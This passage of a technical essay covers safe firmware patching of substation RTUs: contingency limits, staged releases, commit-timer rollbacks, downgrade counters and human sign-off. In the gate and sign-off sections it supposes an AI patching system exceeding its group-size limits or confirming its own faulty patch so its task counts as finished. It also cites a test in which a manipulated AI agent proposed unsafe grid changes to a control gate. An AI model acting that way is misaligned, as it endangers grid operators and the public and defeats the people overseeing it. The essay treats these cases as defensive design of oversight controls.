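The choice of grid model also matters. On a small network carrying 130% of its usual load, Sou and Sandberg's method produced a schedule with nine slots. A cruder model produced one with only four, which a utility would have wrongly believed was safe. Failures during that shorter schedule could have pushed voltages below the limit in three slots and overloaded a line in one of those. All these results come from simulations. The method assumes that protection isolates a faulty inverter quickly and that its update is then rolled back, and it does not cover faults that appear weeks later.

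AI agents can already help with such studies. *GridMind* (2025) describes an agent that uses standard solvers to simulate the loss of each transmission element in turn, then ranks the elements by importance. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes another that disconnected a line in a simulated network, found two voltages too high, lowered the generators' settings and confirmed that the problem was gone. Neither agent installs patches. The expected role in real control rooms is more modest. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning as a source of recommendations for operators. Using an agent to prepare a contingency study is fairly safe, because a conventional solver does the calculation and an engineer can repeat it. The engineer would have to extend GridMind's method from single losses to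 the loss of whole groups.

For the invented utility, an engineer assumes that any newly patched RTU might open all its breakers on the first day after the patch. After a day without trouble, the RTU no longer counts towards the limit. All the results are invented.

| Conditions | Most RTUs the utility may patch in one day |
|---|---|
| Mild weekday, everything in service | 4, none of them neighbours |
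| Summer or winter peak | 1 |
| Major line or generator out of service | 1, well away from the outage |
| Storm under way or forecast for the next day | 0 |

Twelve of the 80 substations fail the study even on their own, because too many lines meet there. At these sites the crew disconnects the RTU's breaker outputs before the restart, and someone stays on site for a day to operate the breakers by hand. The RTU then cannot open a breaker by mistake, so the worst remaining failure is losing monitoring and remote control at one substation.

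### Storms, peaks and planned outages

A group that is safe in April may be too large in July because, as Ten and colleagues note, a substation's importance changes with the load on the grid. NERC's planning standard requires yearly studies of peak and off-peak load. Planners must also assess selected planned outages under the conditions they expect at the time. These studies look a year or more ahead, so the control room should rerun its own study on the morning of the installation, using the lines and generators available then.

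A day with low demand can still be unsafe. Utilities often take lines out for maintenance in mild seasons because demand is low, and each outage uses up some of the spare capacity. Strong local generation can also cause problems. In Sou and Sandberg's test with many inverters running at full power, the cruder model again produced a schedule that could break the voltage limits.

The utility should stop installing the patch when a storm is forecast, even if only half of a group has the new firmware. Lines are more likely to fail during a storm, and the crews are busy. The remaining RTUs can wait behind the length filter for a few more days.

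### Groups of 1, 4, 15 and 60

The daily limit deals with faults that appear within a day. To catch slower ones, the utility releases the patch in stages. It patches 1 RTU and watches it for two weeks, then patches 4 more and watches again, then 15, and finally the other 60. At four RTUs a day, the last group takes 15 working days. CrowdStrike released its faulty 2024 update without stages, and it crashed millions of Windows computers.

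If a fault shows on each patched RTU with probability p during the watch period, independently of the others, the chance that it shows on none of n RTUs is (1 − p)^n, as with the repeated bench tests.

| RTUs patched so far | Fault still unnoticed if p = 20% | Fault still unnoticed if p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 98% |
| 5 | 33% | 90% |
| 20 | 1% | 67% |

A fault that shows on one RTU in five has only about a 1% chance of reaching the last group unnoticed (0.8^20). If it shows on one in fifty, the chance is about 67% (0.98^20). The real chance is slightly lower if the fault can also appear later, because the early RTUs stay in service while the utility watches the later groups. But the utility would need to watch 149 RTUs to have a 95% chance of catching the rarer fault in a single watch period, and it owns only 80.

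Missing a rare fault may not matter much if the RTUs fail independently. At a 2% fault rate, about one RTU in the last group would show the fault during its watch period, and a crew could deal with that. Faults that depend on outside conditions are far more dangerous, because they can affect every patched RTU at once. The watchdog fault in version 4.2.1 would probably have appeared on none of the 80 RTUs in calm weather and on all of them in a storm.

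Larger groups would not help with a fault like that. Suppose a storm severe enough to trigger it occurs in one two-week period in ten (another invented figure). The chance that all three watch periods pass without one is 73% (0.9^3), however many RTUs the utility is watching. The utility would have to wait more than a year to be 95% sure of seeing a storm. A bench test can simulate storm traffic in hours, so a staged release cannot replace it.

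Some faults appear only after a device has run for a long time. NERC's *Firewall Failure After Time Limit Exceeded* (2018) describes a firewall that stopped passing traffic because it had a hidden limit of 213.5 days of continuous running, far longer than any practical watch period. The backup had been running for about as long, so it failed too. If the utility had restarted the two firewalls a month apart, the backup would probably still have been working when the first one stopped. The vendor had published a warning about two months earlier, but in a blog post, which the utility did not treat as urgently as a security bulletin.

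Staging therefore also keeps the RTUs from all restarting on the same day, so a memory leak or a run-time limit would affect them over several weeks instead of all at once.

The choice of RTUs for the early groups also matters. Nine of the 80 have hardware revision C, and a random first five would have a 54% chance of including none of them. The first RTU should be at a small substation where a failure would do little harm. The next four should include a revision C unit and one at one of the largest substations, where the longest polls occur. Neighbouring substations should go into different groups as far as possible. The 2018 coloring-games paper distributes different security software among substations using a related idea based on graph colouring, in which neighbours must have different colours.

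Once the last group has the patch, all 80 RTUs run the same code, so staging no longer protects against a fault that appears later. The utility could leave a few RTUs on the old firmware for several more months, provided that the length filter stays in front of them. These RTUs would still have the parser flaw, but they would keep part of the network visible if a late fault stopped all the others from reporting.

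### The RTUs that have to wait

Security staff may object that this plan leaves 60 RTUs vulnerable for at least six weeks after the utility has a tested patch. This is a serious objection, because attackers can use the new firmware to find the flaw. The invented figures from the earlier cost comparison give an idea of how long a delay is worthwhile.

A tested patch had a 0.5% chance of failing, and a failure cost 40 units per RTU, so staging can save at most 0.2 units for each RTU in the last group. The cost of waiting depends on how easily an attacker can reach the RTU:

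| RTU | Risk per day of waiting | Delay that a saving of 0.2 units can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated, behind the 80% shield | 0.004 units | 50 days |
| Isolated, no shield | 0.02 units | 10 days |
| On the internet, behind the 80% shield | 0.2 units | 1 day |

The three watch periods take 42 days, so the plan is barely worthwhile for isolated RTUs behind the shield and much too slow for the others. The utility should disconnect any RTU that is on the internet, or patch it as soon as the first patched RTU has run for a day without trouble.

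These figures treat each RTU separately. The utility has only five crews, so losing 60 RTUs in one night would probably cost more than 60 separate failures. That favours smaller groups. But the figures also understate the damage an attacker could do by reaching all 60 at once, so accounting for simultaneous losses does not settle whether smaller groups are better.

Staging often adds less delay than it seems to. The utility could not patch all 80 RTUs tonight anyway, and if its normal maintenance windows are spread over several months, staging mostly changes the order in which crews visit the substations. Where the windows are closer together, a sensible compromise, suggested by Sou and Sandberg's method, is to calculate the largest safe group and patch those devices together instead of cautiously patching one at a time. For each event that would make it patch sooner, the utility should also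 decide how much to shorten the watch periods.

### Limits that the patching system cannot change

A limit on group size is of little use if the AI system managing the patches can exceed it. The system might misread the limit, work from an old device list or conclude that finishing early would be safer. It should have no password for the RTUs and no network route to them. Instead, it should send requests to a separate program, called a gate, which holds the credentials and installs a patch only if the request meets set rules. Engineers change those rules through an account that the AI system cannot use.

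| Limit | Setting in the invented case | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 1, then 4, 15 and 60 | The gate counts patched RTUs, not requests, so 60 requests for one RTU each cannot get round the limit |
| Rate | Up to 4 a day, as the contingency study allows | The gate uses its own clock, and the control room has a switch that stops all installations |
| Allowed devices | The 80 RTUs, listed by serial number | The gate reads the serial number from the device before sending the file |
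| Safety systems and protection relays | No automated patching | They have no network connection to the gate; where a controller has a key switch, the key stays in the position that blocks programming |
| Redundant pairs, such as the control servers | One unit at a time | The gate refuses to patch a unit until the other has run without trouble for an agreed time |

The limit on redundant pairs would have helped the utility whose weekly update stopped generation control at both its control centres. The limit has to apply across sites, because the two halves of a pair may be in different cities. The allowed list also needs protecting, because a patching system that can add devices to it could add a relay by mistake.

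*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested a similar gate for AI agents that propose changes to a power grid, such as opening a line. The agent has no credentials for the equipment. The gate simulates each proposal on a model of the grid and releases it only if the result stays within limits. In 500 trials, a program standing in for a manipulated AI agent made 421 unsafe proposals, and the gate released none of them. A filter that looked for suspicious wording let 210 through. The gate's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test used the same grid model to classify proposals as unsafe.

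In Rafy's next test, the gate accepted about 10% of the unsafe proposals when the real capacity of the lines was 5% lower than in the gate's model, and about 30% when it was 20% lower. The test used a small, 14-node network and no live AI agent, so the exact figures will not carry over to a real utility. But a patch gate could go wrong in the same way. For example, if its records listed the two control servers as unrelated machines, it would let the patching system restart both together.

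*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) argues that if the gate and the AI agent rely on the same measurements and records, one error can mislead both, so their agreement proves nothing. The invented utility's gate should therefore check the polling records on the control server and get the list of outages from the control room, rather than accept the patching system's report that the last four RTUs are healthy. It should refuse the next group if either source is missing or out of date.

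## Preparing the rollback before the patch goes in

The gate limits how many RTUs a bad patch can reach, but someone still has to restore the ones it reaches. An armed rollback is a tested return to the earlier state, prepared, with its triggers set, before the patch goes in. Without one, when an RTU stops responding, the crew has to find the old firmware, a cable that fits and someone who knows the password, while the operator cannot see the substation.

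### What the crew needs beforehand

The crew needs a copy of this RTU's firmware (version 4.2.0), control logic and settings. They should check the firmware's hash and read the logic and settings from the RTU that day, because the archive may be out of date. An engineer who knows the site should confirm that the settings are right. In Help Net Security's *The energy sector's OT cybersecurity talent is retiring* (2026), Shankar Somasundaram, who runs the device-inventory company Asimily, says he has seen plants restore a controller from a backup after the only engineer who understood its configuration had left, so nobody could tell whether the restored state was correct.

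The copy usually travels on a laptop or USB drive, which can also carry malware. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organisation. In the survey, 24% of respondents named compromised removable media, including engineering laptops, as a way into industrial networks, up from 15% a year earlier. The crew should use a laptop reserved for this task.

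They also need a way to restore the copy without the network, for example through a serial port on the RTU, with the right cable, the vendor's loading tool and a password that works when the login server is unreachable. Somebody should already have used exactly this equipment to restore a spare RTU of the same hardware revision. Somasundaram says backups often behave differently than expected if nobody has restored them to a live controller.

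If the RTU is beyond repair, the crew replaces it. Each crew should carry a tested spare with firmware 4.2.0 already installed, and a revision C unit when the site has one. The vendor's engineer should be on call, but the plan should work without a visit. Somasundaram describes plants that expected to solve the problem by phone and then waited two weeks for a specialist to fly in. His company sells to these plants, but his account doesn't depend on its product.

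For the first RTUs, the crew stays on site until the operator accepts the patch. Later, the utility might let a crew leave sooner if the plan states how long the crew would take to return and the control room agrees that it can do without the substation for that long.

The last item is a written procedure for running the substation by hand. It specifies who reads the instruments, how often they phone in, which breakers they may operate and who can order manual operation. It should also include the number of people needed. Keeping one person at each substation in 12-hour shifts takes 8 shifts a day for a group of four substations and 160 for all 80. The utility can probably staff one group but not all 80 substations.

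### Two firmware images and a watchdog

Many devices have room for two copies of their firmware. Suppose the invented RTU does, with version 4.2.0 in slot A. The update then works like this:

1. The crew writes version 4.2.2 to slot B while the RTU goes on running from slot A.
2. The bootloader, a small program that runs first at every start and that the patch does not touch, checks the new file's signature.
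3. The crew sets a flag that means "try slot B once" and restarts the RTU.
4. The bootloader clears the flag, then starts version 4.2.2.
5. If somebody confirms the patch, the bootloader makes slot B the normal choice. Any restart before then brings back version 4.2.0.

Clearing the flag before starting the new code makes this safe. If version 4.2.2 crashes or the power fails during the first start, the flag is already gone and the next start uses slot A. A hung program cannot restart itself, so the watchdog timer has to do it. Even if the first start hangs for 90 seconds before the watchdog acts, the old firmware is running again about three minutes after the first restart. A similar mechanism could have helped the Polish wind and solar farms, whose RTUs went into reboot loops, though an attacker with enough access might have overwritten both slots.

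The old copy is useful only if the new firmware cannot damage it. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft that NIST finalised in 2018, recommends protecting the recovery image and the recovery program independently of the running firmware. The draft covers PCs, servers and network equipment, but Regenscheid expects most of its advice to suit other devices. *Mutable Code/Data Recovery*, from the chip maker Microchip, similarly describes keeping a copy of the firmware and its configuration data away from the main one. An update that also replaces the bootloader loses this protection. The binary comparison in the evidence file would reveal such a change.

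Keeping two firmware images and a watchdog protects against firmware that fails to run, but not against firmware that runs well and ignores messages from the control server. Many designs let new firmware mark itself as good once it has started, so firmware with a patched parser that rejects every 256-byte message would pass that check.

### The commit timer

A commit timer reverses a change unless someone confirms it in time. The best-documented example is the "commit confirmed" command in Junos, the operating system of Juniper's network equipment. According to Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, the device applies the new configuration and waits 600 seconds by default for confirmation. If none arrives, it loads the previous configuration.

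Network engineers use a rollback timer because a mistake can cut off the connection they need to fix it. In *junos config commit question* (DeLong, 2022), a thread on a network operators' mailing list, DeLong suggested undoing a bad change by entering a rollback command. Jay Hennigan replied that this fails if you are working remotely and the first commit cuts off your access. DeLong answered that someone in that position should have used the timer.

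This problem is even worse for the invented RTU, because a reversal command is a message and the patch changed the message parser. If the new parser wrongly rejects messages, it may reject the command to reverse the patch. The trigger therefore has to work when the patched device cannot communicate, and a timer does because it fires when no message arrives.

Junos keeps running while its configuration changes, so it can count down the ten minutes. A firmware patch replaces the program doing the counting, so an RTU's timer should run on a separate chip that the new firmware cannot stop and that restarts the RTU when time runs out. If the RTU has no such chip, the crew can bring a box that cuts the power after ten minutes. The box could also restart a healthy RTU by mistake, so the crew should test it on the spare first.

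The confirmation should take the same route as an ordinary breaker command, from the operator's screen through the control server to the RTU. If that route is broken, the confirmation cannot arrive and the RTU returns to the old firmware. A crew member who confirmed from a laptop plugged into the RTU would leave untested the part of the route most likely to have failed.

### Who can disarm it

A program that can send the confirmation can also cancel the rollback. According to Juniper, a client can postpone the rollback deadline any number of times by repeating the provisional commit. Juniper's management platform, Junos Space, can also confirm or reverse a change based on its own check. This is convenient for a company with thousands of routers, and reasonable if the check is good.

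An autonomous patching system should not be able to confirm its own patch on a controller. If it misunderstood the protocol when it wrote the patch, it will probably misread the RTU's replies in the same way and confirm a patch that doesn't work. It might also confirm because a reversal would leave its task unfinished. Only the operator's account should be able to confirm a patch, and the patching system should have no way to extend the timer, erase slot A or replace the bootloader. It can still recommend a reversal to the operator.

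Some owners may not know whether they meet this condition. Help Net Security reports that in the SANS survey on AI, 26% of operational AI deployments could write data or commands back to control systems, and respondents were unsure about another 26%. Those systems mostly adjust processes and do not install patches. But the cloud host, the AI supplier and the automation vendor each run part of such a system, and according to the survey report, none of them documents whether the whole system can send commands. An owner should find out by trying it on the test bench.

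### Triggers that people can measure

Before the patch goes in, the utility should write down the numbers that would trigger a rollback, because "Reverse the patch if there are problems" is too vague to act on at two in the morning. The example numbers here are invented, and the cycle-time limit is slightly above the 42 milliseconds measured on the bench.

| Signal | Threshold | What happens |
|---|---|---|
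| Failed start or watchdog restart before confirmation | 1 | The bootloader starts version 4.2.0 |
| Slow cycle | Any pass over 45 ms before confirmation | The operator does not confirm |
| Lost polls after the restart | 12 in a row, or one minute | The operator does not confirm, and the crew may press the recovery button |
| Disagreement with an independent sensor | More than 2% on three readings in a row, under steady load | The operator does not confirm |
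| Wrong breaker position | 1, compared with what the crew sees | The operator orders a reversal |
| Watchdog restarts after confirmation | 2 within 24 hours | The operator chooses a moment to reverse |
| Operator command | 1, without having to give a reason | The crew or the RTU reverses at once |

The sensor has to be independent of the RTU. If the RTU gets its reading of the line current from a protection relay, comparing the two only shows that the number arrived intact. The current at the far end of the same line is a better check, since the two currents should be nearly equal. Another substation's RTU reports that reading, and it should still be running the old firmware, because otherwise both RTUs might be wrong by the same amount.

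Operators may give the order by phone when the network is down. Help Net Security reports that plants often approve field changes by phone once someone recognises the caller's voice. It also reports that one in five respondents had encountered deepfake-assisted attempts to deceive site staff. Before acting on such a call, the crew should ring the control room back on a number they already have.

Confirmation ends the automatic protection, but the old firmware should stay in slot A at least until that group's watch period is over, because a memory leak will not show up in ten minutes.

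### Thirteen minutes without one substation

The ten-minute timer starts once the new firmware is running. Its worst case is a patched RTU that starts normally but never answers a poll.

| Time | At the RTU | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Restart begins | The substation disappears |
| 1:30 | Version 4.2.2 is running, and the timer starts | Polls go unanswered |
| 2:30 | No change | Twelve polls lost; the crew begins phoning in readings |
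| 11:30 | The timer runs out, and the RTU restarts into version 4.2.0 | Polls still go unanswered |
| 13:00 | Version 4.2.0 is running | The substation reappears |

The total is 90 + 600 + 90 = 780 seconds, or 13 minutes, during which the control server misses about 156 polls. If one command is sent each day at a random time, it has a 0.9% chance of falling in this gap, compared with 0.1% for the gap caused by a successful restart. A crew member who presses the recovery button at 2:30 would have the substation back at 4:00.

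Shortening the timer shortens the gap by the same amount, but the crew needs time for its checks. If it takes six minutes to read back the settings, compare measurements and send a test command, a five-minute timer would reverse every good patch before the crew finished, while a ten-minute timer would leave four minutes to spare.

If the trigger depended on a working network connection, the gap would last until someone reached the site or reloaded the firmware by hand. At the earlier invented rate of four hours per site, the gap would be 240 minutes instead of 13. The difference grows if a whole group fails, because the RTUs can all return to the old firmware at the same time, while five crews can repair only five RTUs at once.

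### False triggers

Another engineer in the mailing-list thread sets an egg timer to beep three minutes into a provisional commit with a five-minute limit. Otherwise the engineer forgets to confirm, and Junos undoes a good change. Junos sends its own beep only after the reversal. DeLong pointed out that the lost change is easy to recover, since Junos stores both the change and the reversal as full configurations.

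A false reversal is more harmful on an RTU, because it causes another 90-second restart, brings back the parser flaw and requires the patch to be installed again. The control room should therefore have an alarm that sounds a few minutes before the deadline. Someone other than the operator watching the grid could be responsible for answering it.

Overly sensitive thresholds cause more false reversals than forgetfulness does. Suppose the radio links lose one poll in a thousand at random. The server sends each RTU 120 polls in ten minutes, so a rule that reversed the patch after one missed poll would have an 11% chance of reversing a good patch (1 − 0.999^120), or about nine needless reversals over 80 RTUs. Twelve random losses in a row would practically never happen. But a fading radio link drops many polls together, so the crew should check the link before blaming the firmware.

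### Reversal during a grid disturbance

Suppose lightning hits a line six minutes after the restart. The operator is busy with tripped breakers and forgets the timer. Four minutes later, a healthy RTU restarts while the operator is trying to use it.

If the RTU has stopped communicating, the reversal should go ahead, because the operator has nothing to lose from a restart and the old firmware may restore contact with the substation. If the RTU is still answering polls, the operator should be able to postpone the reversal once, by a fixed 20 minutes. Unlimited extensions, which Junos allows, would let operators in a busy control room leave an unconfirmed patch in place all night.

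A disturbance can also set off a rollback trigger when the patch is not at fault. During a short circuit, the current may rise tenfold for a fraction of a second, and two instruments that sample it at slightly different moments will disagree by far more than 2%, so the sensor rule in the table applies only under steady load. The watchdog-restart rule still applies during a disturbance, because storm traffic might expose a timing fault in the patch. An RTU that restarts three times an hour is out of the operator's sight for four and a half minutes of that hour, at unplanned moments. Reversing the patch puts it out of sight once, for 90 seconds, so the operator should order the reversal at the first lull.

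A protection relay should never roll back a patch automatically while it is protecting a live line, because it may trip wrongly, or not at all, during the restart. Engineers should first take the line out of service or make sure that a second relay with different firmware is protecting it.

### What a reversal cannot undo

Returning to version 4.2.0 restores the old code but may not restore the data it needs. Regenscheid points out that updated firmware must handle data written by an earlier version, and gives vendors three options: stay compatible with the data, convert it, or at least reset it to default values. A reset may be tolerable on a laptop, but an RTU that resets its current ratio will report wrong measurements. If version 4.2.2 converts the settings to a new format, version 4.2.0 may be unable to read them after a rollback. The crew's copy in the old format solves this, as long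 as the bootloader or the crew loads it along with the old firmware.

Encryption keys can cause similar trouble. If the new firmware sets up new keys with the control server and both delete the old ones, the old firmware will start correctly after a rollback but be unable to communicate. The server should keep the old keys until the watch period ends.

Whatever the format, a rollback loses some information, which may include the RTU's counters, running timers and event records from the time it ran the new version. These records would help the vendor find the fault, and Regenscheid warns that overwriting the failed image during recovery can destroy evidence. The crew should copy the logs and the failed firmware before rolling back, if the rollback can wait that long.

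Rolling back a patch does not undo its physical effects. A breaker that the faulty patch opened stays open after the rollback, and the operator has to find out whether anyone is working on the line before closing it. Restoring the old firmware does not refill a drained tank or repair a pump that ran dry. If a device can do this kind of damage within seconds, a ten-minute rollback timer is little help, so the crew has to block the device's outputs before installing the patch.

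### Downgrade protection

Security engineers have spent years trying to stop devices from accepting old firmware. An old version still has a valid signature from the vendor, so an attacker who can load firmware may install it and then exploit a flaw that a later version fixed. *TID-216*, an entry in the catalogue of threats to embedded devices kept by the US non-profit MITRE, gives the hacking group BlackTech as an example. The group installed older firmware, exploited its flaws to run modified code in memory, and moved from companies' foreign subsidiaries to their headquarters.

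The usual defence against firmware downgrades is a counter that can only go up. Suppose version 4.2.0 carries the security number 7 and version 4.2.2 carries 8. Once the RTU's counter reaches 8, the bootloader rejects anything lower, including the copy of 4.2.0 in slot A. The armed rollback then fails, even though the utility tested it on a bench unit whose counter was still at 7.

What matters is when the counter goes up. MITRE's *MID-030* describes two methods:

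| The counter rises | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically, once the new firmware has loaded and passed its signature checks | An attacker has no time to reinstall the old version | The owner cannot go back, even if the patch is faulty |
| On command, after a management service has found no faults | The owner can try the patch first | The old version remains installable until the command arrives, and an attacker may block the command |

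MITRE adds that in the second design, an attacker who keeps blocking the message might prevent a device from ever starting, and that anyone who can falsely raise the counter could make the device unusable. It advises designers to consider carefully whether they want this protection at all. This advice suits controllers, because one that refuses to start may be worse than one with an old flaw.

In NIST's draft, Regenscheid wants the update mechanism to be able to block *unauthorised* returns to a vulnerable version, but recognises that an authorised return can rescue a device from a bad update. One way to distinguish authorised from unauthorised returns is to require someone at the device to act, for example by pressing a button or moving a jumper on the circuit board. A remote console does not count, because malware could imitate it. The draft also allows someone on site to load earlier firmware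 on a device that otherwise forbids it.

A physical button would suit the substation crew, but the commit timer has to work before anyone presses it. The best arrangement for the invented RTU is to let the bootloader return to slot A automatically until the operator confirms the patch, after which a return should require the button. An engineer outside the patching system should raise the counter from 7, and only once the watch period is over. The owner should ask the vendor in writing at what point the counter rises, then repeat the return test on a spare at each stage.

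If the counter has already gone up, only the vendor can make the old firmware installable again. MITRE notes that vendors can repackage old firmware under a new number. The vendor could prepare this file before the rollout so the utility doesn't have to wait, but it would be a validly signed copy of the vulnerable firmware, and every protected RTU would accept it. Anyone who stole it could undo the patch across the vendor's customers. If the vendor makes such a file at all, it should install only on RTUs with the utility's serial numbers, and only with someone at the device.

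### The flaw comes back too

Rolling back the patch restores the RTU's parser flaw, so the length filter must still be in place and working. The crew should test the filter before installing the patch. The utility's records should list the RTU as vulnerable from the moment it reverts, or someone may remove the filter thinking the patch is still installed.

An attacker could cause the reversal by blocking the operator's confirmation for ten minutes, and could then exploit the old parser. Regenscheid describes a similar problem, in which a recovery policy keeps restoring the version that was attacked and the attacker keeps breaking it. Automatic reversal should therefore happen at most once per installation. After that, the RTU stays on the old firmware, the gate stops the rollout, and a person finds out why the confirmation did not arrive.

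### How well recovery works in practice

Most published evidence on recovery concerns cyberattacks, which usually leave more to repair than a failed patch does. The SANS Institute's annual survey (2025) found that almost one incident in five took more than a month to remediate fully. Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026) reports a Honeywell survey in which the most serious incidents caused an average of 16.2 hours of downtime. Among organisations with a good inventory of their equipment, 42% were running again within six hours, compared with 25% of the others. The second group had only 91 members, and organisations that keep good inventories probably do other things well too.

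Only 15% of survey respondents could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to the SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026). A week after its author, Jason Christopher, presented it, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, included the figure in a report published on 17 November 2026, according to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

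SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours without SCADA or a distributed control system, the equivalent inside a plant. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that, besides the roughly 15% who said yes, 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know, which leaves about 11% who presumably said no. Most respondents therefore could not promise to succeed, though the survey does not show that all 85% would fail. The 40% is the more worrying figure, because people who had rehearsed manual operation would know the answer.

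Security leaders who answered the survey were far more confident. All of them expected to keep running through a complete compromise of their office systems, and 62% expected to do so temporarily on manual controls. SANS cautions that this sample was smaller. The leaders also reported that 83% of their exercises required the IT security team to take part, but only 58% required plant managers and front-line staff, who would have to run the plant by hand.

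Testing seems to help. Among organisations that test their plans at least once a year and include control systems in their wider recovery planning, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Both figures are the organisations' own estimates. The first group is small because only 16% have fully included control systems in their recovery planning and 29% test every year. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that the longest shutdown in the survey lasted a year.

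The 48-hour question matters to the invented utility mainly because a late fault could stop all 80 RTUs after the counter has gone up. Repairs would then take 64 hours of continuous work, and manual operation would need 160 shifts a day. If only one RTU fails, the timer brings it back in 13 minutes and someone is already on site. Before the first installation, the utility should run one substation by hand for a full shift, with the people who would do it in an emergency, and use the result to estimate how many substations it could run that way at once.

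## Human sign-off on production systems

The rollback timer can restore a failed RTU in 13 minutes, but someone still has to decide whether the crew may start. Sign-off means approval by a named person, and the change is technically blocked without it. The hypothetical utility already lets the AI system act alone on test equipment. On the 80 live RTUs, the utility can either require sign-off or let the system install any patch that meets preset rules while people monitor it.

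### The argument for compulsory approval

People who run a grid or plant know things that nobody has recorded. A database may show that a substation feeds a hospital, but not that the hospital's backup generator is disassembled this week. Krans and Idzikowski (2026) call this kind of experience "tribal knowledge" in *Agentic AI in OT*. They work for a company that builds control systems and think AI agents could learn some of it, given the right data and enough time.

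*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports tests of AI reviewers on sets of five short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, in every run. When a bug took knowledge of the field to find, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. In all five runs on a function that interpolated a rate, the reviewer objected to an assumption about sorting but missed the wrong interpolation method and passed the code. Five functions are too few to establish a general rate, but the conventions in an old substation are at least as obscure as those in the tests.

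Errors can also cause irreversible physical harm, as when a faulty patch closes a breaker onto a line where someone is working. Krans and Idzikowski add that models that work well in a plant's normal range can fail at physical extremes. They expect human oversight to continue in high-risk plants however well an AI system performs in tests.

Finally, a person must be accountable for the result, because an AI system cannot lose its job or explain itself to an injured worker's family. Tran makes accountability her main argument in *Why Ungoverned Autonomous Security Decisions Are a Liability in Critical Infrastructure*. She adds that compulsory approval limits what an attacker could do with a hijacked patching platform. This protection works only if the attacker cannot forge the approval from inside the platform.

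Tran works for OPSWAT, which sells a platform where an administrator starts every action. She also overstates how strict the rules are, writing that NERC's CIP-007 requires testing evidence for every change, when its patching rule requires a dated decision on each patch.

### The argument for autonomous patching

Waiting for human sign-off can give attackers time to exploit a flaw. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Autonomous Patching Key to Staying Secure in 2026* describes IT teams that must wait for a plant manager's permission even when a flaw is critical. It argues that spreadsheets, approval chains and emailed maintenance windows cannot keep up with automated attacks. It proposes distributing patches automatically under preset rules but, more moderately than its title suggests, would let people pause the rollout or return to the earlier version.

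The article promotes a class of commercial product, autonomous endpoint management, so both camps have a commercial interest. Its proposal is meant for ordinary computers, many of them plant-floor machines running old versions of Windows or Linux. It makes sense for these machines if they have a tested standby and can restart without stopping anything. A pause button is less useful for a controller, because the restart may already have disturbed the process by the time anyone presses it.

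Human knowledge has gaps too. Krans and Idzikowski describe a change to a welder that causes electrical noise and makes another machine fail occasionally. An operator might take a long time to connect the two, but software comparing data from both machines could do it sooner.

A critic of sign-off could reasonably argue that the false comfort of approval without understanding is a bigger concern than the delay. If the signer cannot judge the patch, the signature mainly serves to assign blame. It may even do harm, because the vendor relies on the utility to check the patch closely while the utility relies on the vendor's tests. The value of approval therefore depends on how many faulty patches the approvers stop.

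### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information contradicts it. There is little evidence about it from control rooms. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process with an automatic alarm and fault-diagnosis system. For some of them, the alarms missed faults during training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. The group that had experienced misses later relied less on the alarms and overlooked fewer faults, but was just as likely as the other group to follow a wrong diagnosis.

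Researchers disagree about whether findings on automation failure apply to professionals. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a finding from 18 earlier studies that more automation improves routine work but worsens performance when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning had found no such effect among nuclear control-room crews. Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve failed in that simulation while the support system kept working, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few. They consider the question open. The nuclear study did not test how crews respond to a wrong recommendation, which is the problem facing a person who signs off on an AI-written patch.

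There is even less evidence on grid operators. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) designed a way to measure how operators respond to AI advice on contingencies and tried it on one pilot participant.

Studies of other professions give clearer numbers on how people respond to wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots chose an airport for a diversion, and the AI system favoured one that was running out of capacity.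 Of eight pilots without AI support, one chose that airport without considering the traffic. In three groups of eight with different kinds of support, six, four and three pilots did so, but the groups are too small to settle much.

People do not always over-trust automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine tested paid online workers with no stake in the answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared West Point participants with the general public, both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The utility's protection engineer is an expert with a stake in the answer, so she should do better than the online workers. But *Automation-Induced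 Complacency Potential* notes that experts become complacent too, and that reliable systems make complacency more likely. If 99 out of 100 patches are good, she gets little practice at finding a bad one.

### Anthropic's figures on approvals

The largest recent measurement of approval rates comes from Claude Code, which by default used to ask users before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless.

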